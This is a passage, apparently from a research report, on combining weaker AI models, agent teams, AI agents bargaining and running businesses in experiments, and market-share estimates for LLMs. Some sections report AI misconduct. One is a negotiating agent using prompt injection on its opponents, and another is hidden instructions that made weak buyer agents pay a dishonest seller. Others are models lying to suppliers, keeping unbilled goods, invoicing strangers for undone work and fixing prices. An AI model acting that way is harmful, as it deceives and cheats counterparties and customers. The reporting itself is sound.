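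Correlation also limits averaging, which is the natural way to combine numerical estimates. If each run has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two runs have correlation c, the average of n runs has an error variance of

s² × [c + (1 − c)/n]

If the errors of different runs have a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten runs removes 72% of the error variance. At a correlation of 0.8, ten runs remove 18%, and no number of runs can remove more than 20%. A high correlation is plausible because runs of one model share its training and its reading of the question. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested repeated runs on predictions about new business ventures, running four cheaper models ten times each. Combining the runs slightly raised the correlation between predictions and actual outcomes for three of the models, for example from 0.51 to 0.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but lowered it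 from 0.46 to 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B. More capable models still predicted outcomes better.

### Combining different models

Different models should make less similar mistakes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined the forecasts of pairs of weaker models, with weights fitted to earlier data. In eight of nine groups, at least one pair matched or beat the group's stronger benchmark model. This test favors the pairs, because there were 97 of them and a user would have to know which one to choose.

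Models with different names are not necessarily independent either. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, three open-weight models from two Chinese developers agreed with one another on 78% to 80% of verdicts. Some of that agreement may be on correct answers, but it still leaves less for a second model to add.

How the models interact also matters. In a review, one model answers and another keeps or corrects the answer. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested 48 pairs of open-weight models, with each model taking both roles. Only nine of the 96 combinations beat the stronger model working alone.

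The reviewer too often followed the answer it was reviewing. When asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, the stronger model correctly answered 11 on its own. When it reviewed a weaker model's answer of 10, it copied an incomplete list of primes and also answered 10. Across all pairs, on questions that only the stronger model could solve alone, it corrected the weaker model's wrong answer just 40% of the time.

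Keeping the two answers separate and letting a small statistical program choose between them worked better. The program used clues such as each model's confidence, and it gained 1.2 percentage points over the stronger model at 1.9 times the cost. Always choosing the better answer would have gained 7.6 points. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and mostly answered without extended reasoning, so frontier models may review better.

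Combinations of weaker models do better when every attempt gets a score. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) had five models of 8 to 12 billion parameters repeatedly propose improvements to a program. Together they improved the starting programs by 38%, compared with 12% for the older Llama 3.3 70B, and came within 7.1% of a 122-billion-parameter model. They beat the best of the five working alone by 5.8%, which could be due to chance. The main benefit of combining them was not having to know in advance which small model was best.

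### Routing between models

In routing, a program called a router predicts from the request which model will handle it well or cheaply enough, and sends it to that model. The user pays for one answer instead of several, but the router has to choose before seeing any answers.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks. They found that a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark, or match its accuracy at 85% lower cost. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that each model's chance of success is known in advance. Most of the team works at Martian, a routing company.

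Real routers have achieved much less. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores from those tests for a pool of 20 small models: 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for perfect choice. Part of the gap between the best router and perfect choice is probably luck that no router could predict. If 20 models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 99.7% of the time. In a separate test with 13 larger models, including GPT-5, several routers, including OpenRouter's commercial one, failed to beat the best single model.

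Using the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.1 in the small-model test, more than any router. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) took this approach with newer models, using a table that assigns one model to each type of task. This method got 262 of 294 tasks right in both runs, against 245 for Claude Opus 5, the best single model, and cost 57% less. The lead in accuracy was only just larger than the variation between runs, but the saving was clear. A company that knows what kinds of work it has may therefore need the strongest model for only some of them.

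Routing can also happen within a task. *Maestro* (2026) trains a coordinating model to pick a small specialist for each step of reasoning, and reports results that match or exceed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both of those models had successors by the time the paper came out in May.

### Teams of agents

In a team, agents divide the work or discuss it. In a centralised team, a coordinator splits the task, assigns each part to a different agent, then checks and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another's work directly. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them.

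*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, compared single agents with these teams and a hybrid form. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, giving teams and single agents the same tools and overall computing budget. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns show the change relative to a single agent.

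| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. But crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each depending on the one before, and teams of agents wasted their budget explaining the situation to one another. Across all the experiments, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

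Teams also tended to help less once a single agent solved more than about 45% of tasks. This favours weaker models, which have more room to improve. The rule is rough, since teams gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent solved 63%, and almost nothing on command-line tasks, where it solved 34%. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so their individual results are very uncertain.

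Strong models can also work in teams. On financial analysis, centralised teams of Google models averaged 74%, compared with 47% for single OpenAI models, but centralised teams of OpenAI models reached 79%. Mixing strong and weak models brought little benefit. In a small test on web research, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the strong model.

Communication soon limits how large a team can usefully get. Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns grows roughly with the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a large team more than triples its turns. Performance peaked at seven agents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. These figures are for particular ways of organising a team, and a better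 design might support more agents.

### Where numbers can replace capability

An exchange rate exists where the weak model has a real chance at the task and checking is cheap and accurate.

| Kind of task | Can more attempts or agents replace capability? | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Yes | Proofs the weak model never finds |
| Software with thorough tests | Yes, often with only a few attempts | Blind spots and wrong programs that pass |
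| Questions with one short answer | Partly, through voting | Wrong answers that recur |
| Forecasts | Slightly with one model, more with different ones | Shared errors |
| Research that splits into separate parts | Yes, with a coordinated team | The cost of communication |
| Plans in which each step depends on the last | Not by adding agents | Lost context |
| Anything the weak model never gets right | No | The model itself |

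Much commercial work, such as writing a legal argument or a business plan, has no automatic verifier, so a person has to judge each attempt. Suppose each check in the worked example costs $2. The weak model then costs $2.025 per attempt and needs 6.7 attempts per success, so each success costs $13.50. The strong model costs $3 per attempt and needs 1.7 attempts, so each success costs $5. The weak model is cheaper only if each check costs less than 30 cents, or 30 seconds of work at $36 an hour.

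## Experiments in which stronger and weaker AI agents trade and compete

In the sampling experiments, a weak model that failed could try again, but a trading agent rarely can, because the other side can accept a bad offer immediately. Researchers have measured how much the weaker agent loses as a result in one-to-one bargaining, simulated marketplaces and businesses, and a few contests with real money.

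### Bargaining

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller saw an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

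Zhu and colleagues estimated the monetary value of the capability gap by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as weak. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. The table shows how the sale price changed when a weak model took one side.

| Weak model | Price when it sold to R1 | Price when it bought from R1 |
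|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −14% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −8% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −7% | +1% |

The weak sellers lost 9.5% of the price on average, and they must have lost a larger share of their profit. If an item costs the seller 80% of its usual price, a 9.5% lower price removes almost half the profit. Weak buyers lost less, probably because both sides knew the retail price. A buyer who paid it in full missed only the 6% discount, while a seller could end up accepting wholesale cost or less.

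OpenAI's o3 bargained hardest, conceding least as a seller and winning the largest discounts as a buyer, but it closed too few deals to make the most money. GPT-4.1 had the highest total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, which closed many deals at thin margins. Some of the weak models' losses also came from failing to follow instructions. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its budget 12% of the time, compared with 1.7% for R1, though the small GPT-4o-mini did so only 0.4% of the time.

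Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded without human intervention in four copies of the market. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The deals in one of the all-Opus markets were real, and those 186 deals covered about $4,000 of goods.

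For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. All three differences were statistically significant, although Anthropic notes that the price effects may be overestimated if Opus agents also picked better opportunities. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent acting for the same seller got $38 from the same buyer.

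These price gains come at the other side's expense, so they would nearly disappear if everyone upgraded. The two estimates together imply that a sale between two Opus agents would cost only 23 cents more than the same sale between two Haiku agents. Each user still has a reason to upgrade whatever the others do, which benefits the company selling the better model.

How much to pay for a stronger model depends on the price of the item being traded. An extra $2.50 on a second-hand lamp doesn't justify spending much on tokens. The 2% that a weak buyer lost in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues would be $10,000 on a $500,000 house, far more than a long conversation with any current model costs.

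The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice that they had done worse. On a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, though a sample this small would reveal only a strong preference. Users who can't see that their agent did badly have little reason to pay for a better one, so a model's maker may gain fewer sales from a real bargaining advantage than the size of that advantage would justify.

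### Instructions and bargaining style

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for the higher asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and varied only the instructions, the reverse of Project Deal's main comparison. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for GPT-4o-mini, then ran about 120,000 negotiations that paired every prompt with every other. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, and over leases and job offers, where both sides can gain by trading one term for another.

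Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. This earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, even though they got less from each deal. Agents with more dominant instructions got more from each deal, partly at the expense of the total value available to both sides.

The prompt with the best combined score had its agent work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. That agent reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, sending text that the opposing model mistakes for instructions. Its opponents revealed what they would accept, but then rated the experience among the worst in the tournament.

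Instructions can evidently matter a great deal, but they mattered little in Project Deal, perhaps because the employees mostly stated a preference in an interview of less than ten minutes, while the tournament entrants could test and revise a whole strategy. Newer reasoning models may also do, without being told, the preparation that the best prompt demanded from GPT-4o-mini. Neither study tested whether model or prompt matters more, which would require pitting a weak model with an expert's prompt against a strong model with an ordinary one.

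### Marketplaces

A buyer with several sellers to choose from needs less bargaining skill, provided it compares them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study how agents choose. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, with an agent for each. A customer might want flautas from a restaurant with live music, and the agent had to find the cheapest business that offered both. The customer's gain from a purchase was

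U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the requested items, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Forgetting the live music therefore wasted the whole payment.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and open-weight models generally lost more. But GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model, beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market, so the ranking did not simply follow price or size. These comparisons are between whole markets run on different models, so they don't show what a strong agent would win from weak ones in the same market.

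With every model, the customer's agent strongly favoured the first offer. The first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, with the first offer winning 60% of the time and the third 13%.

An agent that accepts the first offer it receives loses nothing if the offers are equally good, but it misses any better offer that arrives later. A business with a cheap model that answers in a second could therefore beat a competitor whose stronger model spends a minute working out a better deal.

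Lengthening the list of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that, with longer lists, agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted one of the early offers. Many weaker sellers can stop a strong seller from charging too much only if buyers compare their offers, but most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on the list.

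Capability gave clearer protection against deception. In one test, dishonest businesses invented awards, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or hid instructions for the customer's agent in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and a small Qwen model were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. The market had no reviews or refunds, and agents could not learn from earlier purchases, so real customers using a weak agent would have some defences missing from this test.

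### Simulated vending businesses

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests business tasks beyond negotiation. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' machines at the same location, where they compete for customers and can email one another.

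Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) has the most recent Arena results. The three models each ran alone six times and then played four games against one another.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

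GPT-6 Sol, the best operator when running alone, also won three of the four games against rivals. But its lead over Opus 5.5 shrank from 56% to 30%, and it lost more from competing than either of the other two models did. Four games are too few to separate second place from third. An earlier Arena contest apparently reversed the solo ranking. Blockchain News reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7, although the solo leaderboard gives Opus 4.7 $10,937 and GPT-5.5 $7,524.

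GPT-6 Sol, the winner in September, was also cheap to run. A simulated year cost $104 in API fees, compared with $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, which holds the solo record of $15,515. Subtracting the fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380, well within the leaderboard's margin of error.

General capability scores did not predict these results well. Claude Fable 5.1 was only two points behind Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it finished the solo year with $5,422, about a third of Astra's balance. The open-weight GLM-5.2 made $8,314. A company that used index scores to choose a model to run a shop could therefore pay more for one that earns less.

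The balances also include money from conduct that might drive away a real business's suppliers. Andon Labs found that all three models lied to suppliers. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had deliberately invented a figure. Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged about 20% less than it had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Dishonesty was not necessary for success, since Astra made the most money and never lied.

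### Contests with real money

Real customers have been much harder to win. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and the means to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

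| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first by spending little, and a model that spent nothing would have beaten it. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra's belief that doing nothing was most profitable came more from pessimism than from data. Fable's 11 sales suggest that it was better at finding customers, but half of its losses came from one business, which sold funeral programmes. Each model ran five businesses, so the ranking is weak evidence of which would do best over a year.

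Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an even less successful trial from September. Seven leading models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours, and none earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The agents used about $2,800 of model time, nearly eight times what they spent on everything else.

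In both trials, every business started with no reputation or customers and had only about three days to find buyers. Neither trial included an established shop run by a weaker model, which might have outsold all the new ones.

Agents in trading contests don't need customers, since anyone can buy and sell at the market price. In October 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade in live markets for 17 days in the first season of Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22.3%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. DeepSeek was the only other model to make money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that GPT-5 finished with $4,126, the lowest balance of the six.

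This is one short run per model, and trading results are mostly noise over such a period. If a trader's excess return averages μ a year and varies with standard deviation σ, the number of years before the average is two standard errors above zero is

T = (2σ/μ)²

An excess return of 20% a year with a standard deviation of 40% would take 16 years to establish. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* gives another reason for caution. In the six-week live trial it describes, only the model differed. Qwen again did best, gaining nearly 10%, but DeepSeek came last, losing 15.1%.

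### Unequal resources and coalitions

All these contests give the competitors the same starting capital and similar access to customers. This isolates the effect of capability, but in a real market the weaker side may have a better location or more existing customers. In the Arena, Opus 5.5 would have needed 30% more money to match GPT-6 Sol, so as a rough estimate, a site with about a third more passers-by might have been enough. Andon Labs could test this by giving the weaker model a busier location or lower wholesale prices, then increasing the advantage until the scores are equal.

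None of the experiments sets one strong agent against several weaker ones acting together. The Arena comes closest, because its agents can make agreements by email. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices in a round from the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing agreement in each of the six Arena games it played. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time.

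Cartels of this kind raise prices for customers and can include the strongest seller, so they are not coalitions against it. In the September games, the two weaker models finished with a combined $16,024, while GPT-6 Sol finished with $10,530. But the weaker models were scored separately, and each could gain by undercutting the other. A fair test of many against one would give the weaker agents a joint score and the same total capital as the strong agent, and let them share supplier quotes and coordinate their prices.

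## How much market share a capability lead buys

Sales records show how many paying customers choose a stronger model when weaker ones are on sale beside it, which the trading experiments could not. Economists use these records to estimate how strongly a model's market share responds to its capability, θ, and to its price, λ. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates so far, though its main subject is how fast models lose their earning power. It grew out of a more theoretical paper from January 2026, *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*.

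### The data and the demand model

Zhang, Zhang and Xu reconstructed the weekly use of each model version on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of the site's public rankings. They matched the versions to prices, speeds and benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, and combined 40 tests into one capability scale with a method much like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale's unit is one standard deviation of capability among the models on sale. The best available model improved by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so a lead of one standard deviation is about a year of progress.

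To get from these records to θ and λ, they used a logit model, a standard tool for studying choices between products. It assumes that each buyer gives every version a score,

V = θk − λ ln(p) + other features

where k is capability and p is the price per token. The buyer adds a random amount for personal taste and circumstances, then picks the version with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent across versions and follow a particular distribution, version i's share of tokens is

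sᵢ = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₀) + e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + …)

V₀ is the score of the outside option, which covers whatever buyers use instead of the versions in the study. Here that means free models, models without benchmark results and a long tail of little-used ones. For two versions with the same other features, the ratio of their shares is

sᵢ / sⱼ = e^(θ(kᵢ − kⱼ)) × (pᵢ / pⱼ)^(−λ)

The main estimates come from 11,004 weekly observations of 261 paid versions. The data stop in May 2026 because OpenRouter's later data list only the 50 largest models individually. The regression holds constant a version's speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open. It also compares each version with others from the same developer, which removes the effect of any general preference for a brand. The estimates are θ = 2.74 (standard error 0.37) and λ = 0.69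 (standard error 0.19).

### What a one-year lead is worth

At equal prices, a version that is one standard deviation ahead gets about 15 times (e^2.74) as many tokens as an otherwise identical version. Its market share depends on how many rivals it has. The table assumes that all rivals are equal and that every buyer chooses either the leader or a rival.

| Equal rivals | Share with no lead | Share with a lead of one standard deviation | Same lead at ten times the price |
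|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 61% | 24% |
| 30 | 3% | 34% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 13% | 3% |

Enough weak rivals can therefore together take most of the market, even though each sells only a fifteenth as much as the leader. The estimate of θ is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 3.5, which implies a share for the leader of between 43% and 76% against ten rivals.

These are shares of tokens. A leader that sells 24% of the tokens at ten times its rivals' price takes 76% of the revenue.

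Actual leads are usually much smaller than a year. In early 2024 the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by 0.76 standard deviations, and by the spring of 2026 the gap had narrowed to 0.39. A lead of that size multiplies sales by about three. Against ten equal rivals, it gives the leader 23% of tokens at equal prices and 6% if the leader's price is ten times theirs.

Small leads matter more when there are few serious competitors. Zhang, Zhang and Xu describe a market with three equal developers, each with 27% of tokens, and an outside option with the other 19%. If one developer moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, roughly three and a half months of progress, its share rises to 46%. If it falls the same distance behind, its share drops to 14%.

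Market share also depends on how a model achieves its capability. At the same measured capability and listed price, a reasoning model had about a seventh of the share of a model that answers directly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu attribute this to the extra tokens that reasoning models use on each task. On these figures, a developer that gained a standard deviation in capability by making its model reason would roughly double its sales rather than multiply them by 15.

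The value of a lead also varies with the type of use. Running the same regression separately for each type gives a θ of 3.03 for programming and 0.54 for trivia. With these values, the leader in the first row of the table would have 67% of the programming market and 15% of the trivia market. The estimates for the other ten uses range from 1.5 to 2.3, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5, so they are hard to tell apart. Programming accounted for about half of the classified tokens and trivia for 0.1%, so the platform-wide θ mostly reflects programming.

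### Quality that benchmarks miss

If more capable models also tend to be more reliable or easier to build with, θ will overstate the effect of capability on sales because it will include the effect of those other qualities. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) describes a case on OpenRouter in which unmeasured quality probably mattered. In spring 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without extended reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still used more, including in two popular coding applications. Fradkin suggests that programmers may have valued something the benchmark missed, or that the applications worked better with Claude.

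When Zhang, Zhang and Xu allowed each developer's general appeal to change every quarter, θ rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.88. It fell to 2.00 when they measured capability only with tests of agents. They also compared their own capability scale with the Epoch Capabilities Index on the 93 versions that both cover, and got 1.85 with their scale and 2.05 with the index. Both are well below 2.74, apparently because these versions differ from the full sample. At those values, an increase in capability of one standard deviation within the group multiplies sales by six to eight. A capability lead clearly attracts buyers, but the figure of 15 could easily be too high.

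Caoui (2025) found a similar mixture in chatbot users' blind comparisons of answers. Perceived quality rose with benchmark scores, but users differed in the length, tone and formatting they preferred, so a less capable model can keep the users who like its style.

### How much a higher price costs the leader

The estimate of λ is less certain than the estimate of θ. If λ is 0.69, a model one standard deviation ahead could charge 53 times as much as a rival (e^(θ/λ)) and still sell as many tokens, which is hard to believe as a general rule.

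Simple comparisons give an even smaller price effect. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Better models cost more but also attract users by their quality, which hides most of the effect of price. The logit model accounts for capability and the other features, and it gives a figure of about 7.5%.

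Some of the problem remains, because sellers can also charge more for advantages that benchmarks miss. Zhang, Zhang and Xu looked for price changes unrelated to quality, first in the weeks after DeepSeek's cheap releases of January 2025, when rivals' relative prices might have shifted. But the same calculation gave a similar answer in all 26 of the eight-week windows they tried, so it reflected only the usual differences between expensive and cheap models. They then used changes in the cost of running models of similar size. Those costs explained why some versions were more expensive than others, but not why any one version's price changed, which rarely happens once a version is on sale.

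They therefore compare 0.69 with two other kinds of evidence. Closed models' sales after changes in their own list prices imply a λ of 0.87, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.49. Profit margins imply 1.39 to 1.87, assuming that sellers maximise profit. If a 10% price rise loses less than 10% of sales, the seller earns more revenue and has fewer tokens to serve, so it would keep raising the price until buyers became more sensitive. A company that underprices to win customers would not do this, and Smolin suspected the leading companies of underpricing. The 73% margin is also a rough figure, based on the prices that developers of open-weight models charge and the lowest price at which another company runs the same weights.

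A higher λ would also raise θ. More capable models usually cost more, so if high prices deter buyers more than the main estimate suggests, capability must attract them more to produce the same sales. In the regressions, θ rises by about 0.15 for every 0.1 added to λ. At λ = 1.87, θ would be about 4.5.

| Lead of one standard deviation over ten equal rivals | λ = 0.69, θ = 2.74 | λ = 1.87, θ = 4.5 |
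|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens at equal prices | 61% | 90% |
| Share of tokens at ten times the price | 24% | 11% |
| Price multiple that cancels the lead | 53 | 11 |

In the second case, charging ten times as much would cut the leader's share of revenue from 90% to about 55%. The leader would do far better by pricing close to its rivals, which would leave them little room to survive just by being cheaper. Whether a lead supports a high price or a large share therefore depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which nobody has measured well. Demirer and colleagues report preliminary short-run price elasticities just above one, nearer the middle of the range than either end.

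### Ten rivals or ten copies of one

The calculations so far treat every rival as a distinct choice, which can distort the predicted shares. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives a famous example from transport research. Travellers choose between a car and a bus that take equally long, so half choose each. If some of the buses are blue and the rest are red, a plain logit model counts three options and predicts that the car's share will fall from a half to a third, even though the colours give nobody a reason to switch to the bus.

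The red bus/blue bus problem also applies to AI models, because developers often adapt the same open-weight model and buyers may see little difference between the results. If the ten rivals in the first table were ten copies of one product, the leader's share would be 94%, not 61%.

A nested logit model corrects for this by putting similar products in a group, or nest. A parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar buyers consider the products within a nest. At σ = 0 the result is the plain logit model, and as σ approaches 1 the whole nest behaves like one product. If a nest contains n equal products, it competes with outsiders as if it contained only

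n^(1 − σ)

Zhang, Zhang and Xu put each developer's versions in their own nest and estimate σ at 0.21, so ten equal versions from one developer count as about six from separate developers. The nests do not account for similarity between models from different developers. Adding the nests also raises the estimate of θ to 3.32. The leader then gets 73% of the market against ten rivals from different developers, or 82% if one developer makes all ten.

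A different grouping produces a much larger correction. In an honours thesis at New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) put all open-weight models in one nest and all proprietary models in another. The data cover 53 models over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk combined the models into 20 products, such as one provider's flagship models or its cheapest ones.

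The estimate of σ was 0.78. When one product's price rose by 10%, demand rose by about 1.3% for others in the same nest and by less than 0.1% for those in the other nest. Buyers who left a proprietary model mostly went to another proprietary model, even though OpenRouter makes it easy to try an open one.

The next table shows how much these values of σ matter. It holds θ at 2.74 and prices equal, and puts all the rivals in one nest with the leader outside it.

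| Equal rivals | Plain logit | σ = 0.21 | σ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 72% | 90% |
| 30 | 34% | 51% | 88% |
| 100 | 13% | 29% | 85% |

At σ = 0.78, the leader loses only five percentage points of market share when the number of open-weight rivals rises from ten to a hundred. One strong proprietary competitor would be a greater threat. This calculation combines estimates from two different models, so it is only an illustration.

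Lisk's result also depends on the assumed size of the outside option. OpenRouter's records show only what people bought there, so Lisk assumed that the full market was twice as large. At 1.5 times, the gap between the two kinds of substitution was about the same. At 2.5 times, it was several times larger, and at three times, σ exceeded 1, which is not a meaningful value in this model. Averaging prices across a provider's flagship models also causes a problem, since the average can fall simply because users move to a cheaper model. The separation between open and proprietary models is probably real, but 0.78 is an unreliable measure of it.

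Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same developer compete more closely with each other than with other models. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users from its predecessor, with no visible loss at GPT-4o or DeepSeek. In a larger set of applications, Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that a new version took somewhat more users from its own developer's models than from others, but the difference could be due to chance. It took no more users from models of similar capability than from the rest, as a plain logit model predicts.

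### How quickly a version loses its share

A version's lead can change after release even though its capability doesn't. Zhang, Zhang and Xu tracked frontier versions, which they define as those in the most capable tenth of versions on sale when they came out. The median frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of the end of its launch period, and over 90% by the end of the first year.

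Four well-known flagship models each faced between 48 and 74 releases of similar or better models from other developers, more than one every two weeks. To work out who took the lost share, Zhang, Zhang and Xu used older versions as a baseline. A model doesn't degrade with age, so a version that is at least 26 weeks old and has not changed its price should be about as attractive this week as last. If the combined share of these versions falls, the alternatives must have improved.

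By this method, newer versions from rival developers took 84% of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14%, and price cuts on older models took almost nothing. Grouping versions by developer raises the developer's own part to about a third, while the rivals' part stays near 80%. The two add up to more than 100% because other changes slightly favoured the old version. The result depends somewhat on the yardstick. Rivals account for 76% to 90% of the loss with minimum ages between 12 and 45 weeks, but 53% with a minimum of 52 weeks.

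Versions that lost market share did not always lose revenue. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold between a typical version's fourth and fifty-second weeks, so the median version's revenue fell by only 8%. Few markets grow that fast, and if OpenRouter had grown only as quickly as the largest developers' total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

Developers lose ground more slowly than their individual model versions do, because they can release new ones. A release that clearly improved a developer's position put it 0.51 standard deviations further ahead of the average of the five leading developers. Six months later, 0.33 of that gain remained, and after a year, 0.20. Anthropic had the largest revenue on the platform in 106 of 116 weeks, although none of its versions led for long.

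### A formula for the decline

The logit model predicts how fast a version should lose share if its own capability and all prices stay fixed while the alternatives improve. Each alternative's appeal grows at the rate θg, where g is its annual gain in capability. The alternatives together hold a share of 1 − s, where s is the version's own share, so the version's share declines at the rate

θ(1 − s)g

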